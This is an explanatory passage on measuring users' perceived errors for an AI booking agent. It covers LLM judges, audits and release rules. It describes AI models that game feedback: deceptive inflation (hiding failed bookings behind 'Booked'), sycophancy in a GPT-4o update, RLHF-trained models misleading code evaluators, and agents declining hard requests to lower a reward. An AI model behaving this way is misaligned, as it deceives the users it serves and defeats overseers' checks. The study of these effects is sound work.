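A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made different mistakes on the 120 labelled conversations. It wrongly passed 13.1% and wrongly failed 13.2%, again as weighted shares of all conversations. When Im added the company's policy to the model's prompt, it wrongly passed none but wrongly failed 42.0%. A team that changes its judge's model or prompt therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity again, even if the agent hasn't changed.

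### Which of these errors carry over to perceived error

Many of the failures that Im's judge passed would not be perceived errors. In one conversation, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so although the policy forbids it. The judge passes the conversation, which is wrong if it is judging task correctness. But the customer got what she asked for and has no reason to think the agent made a mistake, so a judge of perceived error should not flag the conversation.

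In another, a customer asks for a legitimate change to an order, but a faulty safety check blocks it and the conversation ends without the change. The judge passes this one too, apparently because the conversation is polite. A real customer would probably have noticed that the agent hadn't made the change. If so, a judge of perceived error with a similar bias toward polite conversations would miss a real complaint, which would lower its sensitivity.

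The 39.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many perceived errors a judge would miss, and the 1.8% doesn't carry over directly either. A judge of perceived error has to flag a correct refusal if the customer objects, even though a judge of task success should pass it.

The same reasoning applies to Li's finding that judges more often accept the failures of successful agents. A convincing failure can persuade the user as well as the judge, and then there is no perceived error to find. But a judge of perceived error is probably still sensitive to an agent's wording and habits. If it reads only messages, it depends heavily on wording, so a change in how the agent apologises could affect its verdicts more than those of a judge that also sees tool calls.

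### When to label again

Li recommends using a judge's scores to decide which comparisons deserve closer study, and then labelling outputs from both versions. On a benchmark, both versions can attempt the same randomly chosen tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. In live use, an employee sends each request to only one version, so the booking team can instead assign employees to versions at random and label a random sample of threads from each.

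With 500 labels and 3,000 other verdicts per version, tuned prediction-powered inference would give a margin of error of about 3.7 points on the difference between the two rates, so the team could easily miss a real improvement of 2 or 3 points. The tuning also becomes unreliable with very small samples. In Li's simulations on the web tasks, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 89.8% of the time with 20 labelled tasks, and Li suggests 40 as a rough minimum.

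It makes sense to label new threads with every release that changes what the agent writes, and whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. Between releases, labelling 200 threads a month would show whether the judge's overcount was growing. If a release only makes the calendar search faster, the monthly sample is probably enough.

The team can also run the judge every week on the same set of labelled threads, which takes no extra reviewing. This is useful when another company can change the judge, as LangChain can with its detector. A few changed verdicts are normal. When Li had the three judges repeat their verdicts on 100 fixes, they gave the same answer for 86 to 91. But a fixed set contains only old replies, so the team needs labels on new threads to find out whether the judge has trouble with the new version's style.

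### New users and new expectations

The rate can also change when the mix of users changes, even if the agent and the judge stay the same. Suppose 15% of office staff's threads contain a perceived error, compared with 25% of the sales team's. If sales accounts for 28% of threads, the overall rate is 17.8%. If the sales team uses the agent more and its share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 20%, although the rate within each group is unchanged. Evaluators can allow for this by reporting each group separately or by giving the groups the same weights every month.

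New users may also express complaints differently. If the company opens the agent to an office where people write "perhaps Thursday would have been better?" instead of "wrong day", the judge may miss more of their complaints. Li notes that medical researchers have long known that a test's sensitivity and specificity can vary between patient groups. The team should label some threads from any large new group before applying the judge's existing error rates to it.

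Changes in expectations are harder to deal with because they change what counts as a perceived error. Like the experienced users in Google PAIR's music example, employees may come to object to results they would once have accepted. The resulting rise in perceived error is real, and correcting for the judge's mistakes should not remove it. To find out whether a new version also contributed, the team could keep the old version running for a randomly chosen tenth of employees. Both groups' expectations should rise at about the same pace, so a gap between their corrected rates would suggest that the new version affected perceived error.

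## Measuring the gap between perceived and objective error

If the corrected rate of perceived error falls after a release, the booking agent may be making fewer mistakes, employees may be noticing fewer of them, or employees may be complaining less about correct bookings. The conversations alone can't show which of these has happened.

### How three rates combine

The rate of perceived error depends on three other rates. The *objective error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that users perceive as wrong, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that users perceive as wrong. Together they give:

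perceived error rate = detection rate × objective error rate + false-alarm rate × share of correct outputs

Take two hypothetical booking agents. Agent A gets 20% of its tasks wrong. Its users notice 70% of those errors and object to 5% of its correct bookings. Agent B gets 30% wrong, but its users notice only 40% of the errors and object to 3% of the correct bookings.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
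|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Noticed errors | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Missed errors | 600 (6%) | 1,800 (18%) |
| False alarms | 400 | 210 |
| Perceived errors | 1,800 (18%) | 1,410 (14.1%) |

B scores better than A on perceived error, although it makes 50% more errors and its users miss three times as many. About 7% of the bookings that A's users accept are wrong, compared with 21% for B.

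The formula has the same form as that for a judge's flagged share, with users in place of the judge. If users detected errors and raised false alarms at the same rates for both agents, the agent with more perceived errors would also have more objective errors. The ranking can reverse when these rates differ between agents. If users detected about 50% of A's errors instead of 70%, A's perceived error rate would fall to B's 14.1%, even though its bookings would be no better.

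### Confident wording and long answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of people rating language models, found a similar reversal. The researchers told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively and hid that instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for factual errors. They then checked a sample themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

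| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Perceived error was more than two-thirds lower for the assertive answers than for the cautious ones, while the researchers' error count was roughly twice as high. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they noticed at most about 57% of the faulty cautious answers and about 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

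The increase in real errors is less certain than the difference in detection. The reported percentages are consistent with 6 faulty answers out of 48 and 14 out of 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers also have less at stake than someone who needs the answer. Still, the result suggests that a team could lower its agent's perceived error rate just by making the agent sound more confident, and training on people's ratings may have the same effect.

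Length and references can reassure people too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They were academics who knew the study's purpose, but they often gave high scores to long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. In one task, a traveller who wanted to see Japan's cherry blossoms could only go in mid-May. The chatbot suggested festivals that would already be over and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms had usually finished by then. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this.

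The same preference produced false alarms. One evaluator marked down an answer for being too brief, although the researchers considered it clear and complete. Users may therefore complain about an agent that confirms a booking in four words but not about one that gives a longer confirmation.

*Plausibility as Failure* is a qualitative study and gives no detection rate. Some of the errors it describes are also debatable. When the researchers asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, then listed related changes at UNESCO. None of the evaluators reported the answer as faulty. Oliveira and colleagues count this as an error that people missed, but a reader could reasonably have found the list useful.

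### Expertise and the size of the error

Some errors take more knowledge to recognise than users have. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a course on digital circuits to compare chatbots' answers to ten questions on the subject. On the first seven questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, but the students labelled an incorrect answer as correct in 68% of their judgements.

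In the first question, the circuit counts 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then repeats. Two of the three models misidentified it as an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7. Their explanations were easy to follow and looked like something from a textbook, but to catch the error, a student would have had to trace the wiring and work out each step by hand.

The 68% probably overstates how many errors the students missed. Students judged two answers at a time, and those who picked only one as correct had rejected the other. If they always picked just one, they accepted only 34% of the individual wrong answers. The marking was also strict. Two questions asked for circuits that divide a signal's frequency by five or six using prescribed connections. The models' circuits worked but didn't use those connections, so students who called them correct were partly right. Students could also see which company's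 model had written each answer. The researchers used another AI system to compare the answers with the official solutions.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured detection more directly by planting errors. Twelve participants with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were usable after screening. An error counted as caught if the participant rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5.

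| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

Experts caught larger errors more often, which suggests that the errors users miss will tend to be smaller. But the experts still accepted 45% of four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, and they objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

If an agent's users had these detection and false-alarm rates and 20% of its outputs were wrong, the perceived error rate would be 16.8%. That is close to the objective rate, but almost half of the perceived errors would be false alarms, and users would miss 56% of the real ones.

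The experts had several advantages over ordinary users. They had already scored the videos themselves, the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and the screening had removed errors that required outside knowledge. But they were checking a judge's opinions about teaching, which are less clear-cut than a meeting date. An employee who asked for the 13th should do much better than 44% if the agent tells her it booked the 14th.

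Experienced teachers also didn't always know the subject. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, although one said they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI judge caught the mistake. Similarly, an employee knows which day she wants but may not know that London and New York change their clocks on different dates.

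### Time and visible results

Checking takes time, and people may rely more on appearances when there is more to check. Oliveira and colleagues report that this happened as their tasks became denser. But they changed the questions and the scoring forms between rounds, so their study can't show whether dense answers, fatigue or the new forms were responsible.

There is stronger evidence that people need to be able to see the result. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes attached an answer to the wrong question. Anyone who read the question could see the problem, and crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer below the one shown beside it more than 97% of the time. They also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though they had been instructed to judge the facts regardless of the question. An obvious fault can therefore increase false alarms as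 well as detection.

Some agent failures produce nothing that users would see. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 *silent failures*, meaning errors that automated checks did not report, in a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results. One fault removed the text of every reply the assistant sent for 13 hours, which its user would almost certainly notice eventually. By contrast, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking access, and people rarely look at a backup until they need it.

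Other failures produced output that looked normal. After a logging mistake put error messages into the assistant's data, a language model turned them into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The crisis never happened, but the report arrived on schedule and read like any other.

According to Wu, someone reading the assistant's output as a user discovered about 70% of these silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests discovered almost none. The comparison understates what the tests catch, because any fault they caught never became a silent failure. The 70% also can't be read as a detection rate, because the record includes only failures that someone eventually noticed. The data come from one system, whose owner classified the failures with help from an AI model and may have been unusually attentive.

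In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) examined 24 incidents from the same system and concluded that 16 had left no content for a judge that reads messages to examine. For example, a user can notice that yesterday's report never arrived, but such a judge would have no report to read. Of the other eight incidents, the judge could clearly have detected only three and partly detected five. Wu also built an automated observer to look for faults in the assistant's output as a user might. Its rules caught all six test cases based on known patterns but none of the four with new ones.

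Making the booking agent's results more visible would raise its perceived error. Suppose agent B starts confirming each meeting with the date, the guests and the time in every guest's own time zone, and its detection rate rises from 40% to 70%. Its perceived error rate would rise from 14.1% to 23.1%, so a team that looked only at perceived error would reverse the change, even though missed errors would halve, from 18% to 9% of tasks.

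### When the objective check is the weaker one

All of this requires the team to know which outputs are wrong. Software teams often use automated tests as the ground truth, but these tests can pass work that an expert would reject.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of this gap. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents 500 real issues from open-source software projects and runs tests on their fixes. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

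After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR still found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were because the change broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix among them for only one issue.

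To make the adjustment, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. In its example, an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. With only 47 changes, the 95% Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate in the example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

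The study has other limitations. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human contributor normally would. The newest model dated from late 2025, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable changes, but the study does show that passing the tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval.

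It also makes the "false alarm" box harder to interpret. If the tests are the ground truth, a maintainer who rejects a change that passed them is counted as raising a false alarm, even if the maintainer was right because the change broke code that the tests didn't cover.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) as broken. A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

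The faults were of four kinds. Some tests required details that the task hadn't specified and so rejected correct work. Others checked too little and passed incomplete work. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and some misled the model about the correct behaviour.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely. OpenAI also has an interest in how benchmarks score its models and used its own agents in the audit, although the human engineers found more faults than the agents did. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if only about 70% of the tasks are valid, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks.

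The first two kinds of fault would distort a comparison with users' opinions in opposite ways. Suppose a program checks the booking agent's work and requires every event to be titled "Meeting with Dana". It will reject a correct event called "Catch-up with Dana", and if the employee accepts the booking, the team will wrongly record that the employee missed an error. If the program checks the date and time but not the guest list, it will pass an invitation to the wrong Dana, and the team will record the employee's justified complaint as a false alarm.

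### The case for each target

Supporters of perceived error can argue that the user knows what she wanted. A calendar check can confirm that a meeting is at 8 am on Tuesday, but it can't detect that she would rather start at nine or later. The maintainers' reviews had the same advantage over the tests, because the maintainers applied standards that weren't in the benchmark. Perceived error also needs no reference answer, so a team can measure it on live sessions and on tasks with no single correct result, such as drafting an agenda.

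Users can know what they wanted without knowing what they received. The employee in London wanted 3 pm and wrongly believed she had it. Without a reference answer, there is also nothing to correct her when she is mistaken about her own request, as when she types Thursday and insists that she said Friday. Perceived error can also rank two agents in the wrong order, because whether users notice an error depends on the agent's wording and on what it shows them.

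The main argument for measuring objective error is the harm done by errors that nobody notices. A user may be able to fix a noticed error with one more message, while a missed one can leave several people waiting for a meeting that doesn't happen. Suppose users lose three minutes to each noticed error or false alarm and 30 minutes to each missed error. Agent A's users would then lose about 234 minutes per 100 tasks and agent B's about 582, although B has fewer perceived errors. B's users would lose less time than A's only if each missed error took less than about one minute.

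Some missed errors do little harm. If the agent misnumbers the items in an agenda and nobody notices, it has probably done none. False alarms are harmful even though the output was right, because an employee may cancel a good booking and make another by hand. Defenders of perceived error can also point out that a reference answer is somebody's judgement, written in advance and often incomplete. The two coding benchmarks had far more resources than a booking team will have, and both still had serious gaps.

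The choice between the two measures therefore depends largely on what the objective check covers and how much harm a missed error would do. A program can reliably compare dates, time zones and guest lists with a request. It can't reliably judge whether an agenda suits the meeting, so the employee's opinion is probably the better guide there. In either case, the team can estimate how often the two measures disagree.

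### An audit of 4,000 threads

Suppose the judge flags 800 of the 4,000 threads that have a reply a reviewer could assess. The team randomly samples 200 flagged threads and 400 unflagged ones, and auditors determine whether the agent's output in each was objectively wrong. They find errors in 130 of the flagged threads and 40 of the unflagged ones.

The auditors also need a written rule listing the facts to check, such as the meeting's guests, date, time zone and length, and specifying whether violating an unstated preference counts as an error. They need the tool calls and the calendar's history because they are judging whether any output in the thread was wrong. If an agent books a meeting for the 14th and moves it to the 13th after a complaint, the final calendar is correct, and an auditor who looked only at that would count the complaint as a false alarm. Auditors shouldn't see the judge's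 flags, which could influence them.

The next step is to scale each sample up to the group it came from:

| | Threads | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 130 (65%) | 520 | 280 |
| Unflagged | 3,200 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 320 | 2,880 |
| All | 4,000 | 600 | 170 | 840 | 3,160 |

About 840 threads, or 21%, contain an objective error. The judge didn't flag 320 of these, or 38%. It also flagged 280 threads, 7% of the total, in which the output was correct.

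The judge flagged 20% of threads and 21% contain an objective error, but the judge's flags and the audit results differ on about 600 threads, or 15%.

The team audited one in four flagged threads but only one in eight unflagged ones, so each error found in the flagged sample stands for four threads and each in the unflagged sample for eight. Simply dividing the 170 errors by the 600 audited threads would give 28%, which is too high because flagged threads make up a larger share of the audit than of the whole.

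This also makes the unflagged sample the main source of uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval for 40 out of 400 is 7.4% to 13.3%, so between about 240 and 430 unflagged threads contain an error. With the smaller uncertainty from the flagged sample included, the objective error rate is 21% with a margin of about 2.7 points, and unflagged threads account for between 31% and 45% of the errors. Auditing more unflagged than flagged threads was sensible, since an even split of the 600 would have given a wider margin.

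Auditors won't always be able to tell whether a thread contains an error. If the answer for another 20 of the 400 unflagged threads depends on how they read an ambiguous request, the team can calculate the error rate twice, counting those threads first as correct and then as errors. The share of unflagged threads with an error would then be between 10% and 15%, or 320 to 480 threads, before allowing for sampling error.

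### Separating the judge's misses from the users'

In some of the 320 threads with unflagged errors, the employee complained but the judge failed to recognise the complaint, so users did not miss all of these errors. Some of the 280 flagged threads with correct outputs contain no complaint, and the judge flagged them by mistake. If the team treated every flag as the user's opinion, it would attribute the judge's errors to users.

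The remedy is to label the same 600 threads by hand for perceived error, using the specimen rule. At three minutes a thread, this takes one reviewer 30 hours. It should be someone other than the auditor, because a person who has just found the wrong time zone in the calendar will find it hard to judge the thread as the employee saw it. Suppose the labels are as follows:

| Judge's verdict and audit result | Threads in sample | Reviewer found a perceived error | Scaled to 4,000 threads |
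|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, output wrong | 130 | 120 | 480 |
| Flagged, output correct | 70 | 22 | 88 |
| Unflagged, output wrong | 40 | 12 | 96 |
| Unflagged, output correct | 360 | 6 | 48 |

The scaled numbers add up to 712 perceived errors, or 17.8%, which matches the corrected rate for this judge. The team can now fill in all four boxes for its own agent:

| | The user thought it was wrong | The user showed no sign of thinking so |
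|---|---|---|
| **The output was wrong** | 576 | 264 |
| **The output was correct** | 136 | 3,024 |

Users detected 576 of the 840 errors (69%). An estimate based on the judge's flags alone would have been 62%. The difference is proportionally larger for false alarms. Users objected to 136 correct outputs (4.3%), while the judge flagged 280 (8.9%), mostly through its own mistakes.

These estimates depend on small numbers. The estimate that the judge missed 96 complaints in threads with errors is based on only 12 of 40 sampled threads, a share of 30% with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%. To tell whether a new version has changed the detection rate by a few percentage points, a team would need a much larger audit of both versions.

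The 264 apparent misses also include any cases where an employee noticed the error but didn't mention it. The team can't identify these cases from the audit or the hand labels, so it would have to ask the employees.

However, an audit can cover the 6,000 sessions that gave no usable evidence of what the employee thought. The team could check the calendar for 300 of these, chosen at random. If 36 were wrong, about 720 of the 6,000 would contain an objective error. The team should contact those 36 employees, since some of the meetings may not have happened yet. Before telling them what the auditors found, it should ask whether they had noticed anything wrong, because people find it hard to recall what they thought once they know the answer.

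## Using the measure to monitor, to compare and to train

How far a team can rely on perceived error depends on how it uses the measure. If a judge wrongly flags a booking thread for review, a reviewer wastes three minutes reading it. If the same verdict is used to train the agent, the agent may learn to avoid whatever caused the flag, even if that was correct behaviour. The measure therefore needs to be most reliable for training and least reliable for choosing threads to read, with alarms and release decisions in between.

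### Finding threads to read

Broekhuizen and colleagues suggest using the detector's flags to find failures that produced neither a system error nor a user rating, then comparing the flagged threads to look for repeated problems. Even an imperfect judge is useful for this. About 71% of the booking judge's flags are right, so a reviewer will find about 71 complaints in 100 flagged threads, compared with about 18 in 100 random threads with a reply.

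She should also read some unflagged threads, perhaps one for every four flagged ones, and check them against the calendar. Otherwise she will see few of the errors that users missed. This matters more if the team adds flagged threads to its test datasets, as Broekhuizen and colleagues also suggest, because a new version of the agent could pass every test built from those threads and still make errors that users miss, such as booking meetings in the wrong time zone.

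Fixing only what users complain about also raises the share of remaining errors that users miss. In the audit, users noticed 576 errors and missed 264. If the team fixed the causes of half the noticed errors and none of the missed ones, the share that users missed would rise from 31% to 48%, even though no error had become harder to see. A rising number of missed errors is therefore a bad sign, but a rising share may only mean that the team has fixed errors users noticed.

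Flags have stopped helping when reviewers find complaints in flagged threads about as often as in random ones. Another bad sign is when reviewers keep finding problems the team already knows about in flagged threads, but find new ones in the unflagged sample.

### Raising an alarm

A sudden change in the flagged share can reveal a fault that doesn't appear in any log, such as when an agent starts to misread "next Friday". Ordinary error logs are better for detecting outages, because the detector's verdicts can take hours to arrive.

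Each week, the judge can assess a reply in about 1,000 of the booking agent's threads, and it normally flags 20% of those threads. Chance gives the weekly flagged share a standard error of 1.3 points. If the team investigates every change of more than two standard errors (2.5 points), it can expect two or three false alarms a year. With a limit of three standard errors (3.8 points), it can expect one about every seven years. A rise in the true rate from 17.8% to 25% would still exceed the stricter limit in most weeks, but a rise to 20% seldom would. Monthly totals are better for spotting a slow drift like that.

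The team should investigate falls in the flagged share as well as rises. The share can fall because the agent has improved, but also because it has stopped apologising or because annoyed employees have stopped replying. The team can check the share of sessions with a usable reply and the number of events that employees delete and recreate to help tell these causes apart.

Each serious fault the team learns about by another route, such as the help desk, tests the alarm. If the flagged share didn't change during two or three such faults, the alarm isn't working for that kind of error.

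### Deciding on a release

Before releasing a new version, many companies run an *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. Comparing perceived error in the two groups shows how the new version handles real requests, including ones the team hadn't thought to test.

User signals can predict the results of live tests quite well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a "Love Reaction", a heart that users can attach to a reply. For ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the model's average score for replies to 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in actual Love Reactions during live tests. The correlation was 0.95.

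Han and colleagues propose blocking releases that score badly, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because their score mainly reflects a positive tone. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and the correlation might be weaker for one that had.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

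OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

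Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people was likely to pass the test. Perceived error would have had the same weakness, because a user who enjoys being agreed with doesn't think the answer is wrong. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good.

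The booking team could release a new version only if it meets three conditions:

- Perceived error is no higher than before.
- The number of missed errors is no higher.
- The agent completes at least as many requests correctly.

For the last two, the team can run both versions on the same 500 test requests in a copy of the calendar and have a program check each booking. If the versions got different results on 10% of the requests, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.8 percentage points. Missed errors also depend on what users notice, so the team still needs a small audit of live threads. Without these extra conditions, the team would choose agent B over agent A.

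A release rule based on perceived error has probably stopped working if the perceived error rate falls over several releases while the number of wrong bookings stays the same. OpenAI's experience suggests that another warning sign is when experienced testers dislike a version that does better on user metrics.

### Three ways to earn the same reward

The measure is more likely to become misleading when used for training than for monitoring or comparison, because training repeatedly adjusts the agent towards whatever scores well. An agent rewarded for low perceived error can earn that reward by making fewer mistakes, making its mistakes harder to see, or avoiding difficult requests.

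Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 booking requests are hard, with several guests or time zones. The agent gets 10% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones wrong. Users notice 70% of the errors and object to 5% of correct bookings. Here are three hypothetical results of training:

| | Correct bookings | Wrong bookings | Requests declined | Missed errors | Perceived errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 480 | 1,540 |
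| The agent makes fewer errors | 8,892 | 1,108 | 0 | 332 | 1,220 |
| Users notice only 50% of its errors | 8,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 | 1,220 |
| It declines every hard request, and 15% of those users object | 7,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 240 | 1,220 |

All three agents would receive the same reward. Counting missed errors would identify the agent whose mistakes had become harder to see, but not the one that declines hard requests, because that agent has fewer wrong bookings and fewer missed errors than any of the others. But it also makes 1,200 fewer correct bookings than before, so the team has to count correct bookings too.

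### Inflated appearances and costly proof

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) when the people giving feedback see only part of an agent's work and rely on their beliefs for the rest. In RLHF, people compare or rate outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Earlier theory assumed that these people could see everything the agent did.

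Each run of the agent then has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the person would expect it to be worth given what she saw. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is an overestimation. If it is lower, the difference is an underestimation. Averaged over many runs:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Feedback can reward only the apparent value. The agent can raise it by doing better work, but also by increasing overestimation or reducing underestimation. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, each relative to a reference agent:

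- *Deceptive inflation*: people overestimate the agent more than the reference agent, and its apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification*: people underestimate the agent less than the reference agent, but its true value is lower. It has paid too much to make its good work visible.

The paper proves that if training finds the agent with the highest apparent value, and that agent isn't truly the best, then deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur. The comparison is with a truly best agent that doesn't also have the highest apparent value, and the proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The trained agent has a higher apparent value than the best agent but a lower true value, so its overestimation minus underestimation must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation,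 which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

For a small example, suppose the booking tool fails on 20% of requests. A successful booking is worth 10 points to the employee. A failure that the agent reports costs her 2 points, because she has to make the booking herself. A hidden failure costs 10, because she finds out when nobody comes to the meeting. The agent could behave in three ways:

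- *Plain*: it writes "Booked" if the booking succeeds and reports the failure if not.
- *Hiding*: it always writes "Booked".
- *Proof*: it reports failures, and it adds a long log of its checks to each successful booking. The log removes all doubt but costs the employee 1 point of reading time.

The plain agent's true value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points. Its apparent value depends on how much the employee trusts the word "Booked". If she is 90% sure it is true, the message seems worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. If she is 75% sure, it seems worth 5 points.

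| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 75% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Hiding | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Proof | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Hiding earns the highest reward when the employee's trust is above 84%, which is deceptive inflation. Below that, the long log earns the highest reward, which is overjustification. The plain agent is the best of the three but doesn't earn the highest reward at any level of trust.

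Lang and colleagues used similar examples, in which an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent could hide error messages or print far more detail than the person wanted. When they trained agents in simulation, the agents' behaviour changed at or near the level of trust that the theory predicted.

The theory assumes that the person doesn't know how the agent usually behaves. If she knew exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding failures. Real employees are somewhere in between. After a few meetings that nobody attends, an employee's trust might fall from 90% to 75%, and in this example the reward would then favour long logs.

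Lang and colleagues also built the person's beliefs into the training. This produced the best agent in three of four test cases, but it requires knowing what each person believes. The booking team could more simply show the employee the actual calendar entry.

### Evidence from people who checked the work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and to write programs for difficult coding problems.

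For programming, the reward was based on how a hurried reviewer checks code. A pilot study had found that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The benchmark's full set of tests, about 34 per problem, determined whether their judgments were right.

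Approval rose by 14.3 points after training, while correctness barely changed. The share of evaluators' judgements that were incorrect rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. But the faulty programs now often passed those tests, and their fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow made them harder to read. In the story task, with 35 evaluators, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward, again with little gain in correctness.

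Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the story task, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so training could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

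They repeated one of the two versions of the story task with full stories and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but they don't fully explain the original result.

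The programming result is more credible. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the work with human evaluators, but in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

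In a reply in the same post, the original team argues that many companies also shorten inputs to save computing power, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person who has no time to read it. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention either restriction.

The programming figures from Wen and colleagues are best read as an example of what can happen when models are rewarded for much less than the task requires. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. A team that rewards its agent for low perceived error is also rewarding it for less than the task requires, because employees don't look up time zones when they judge its output.

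### A booking agent that learned to lie

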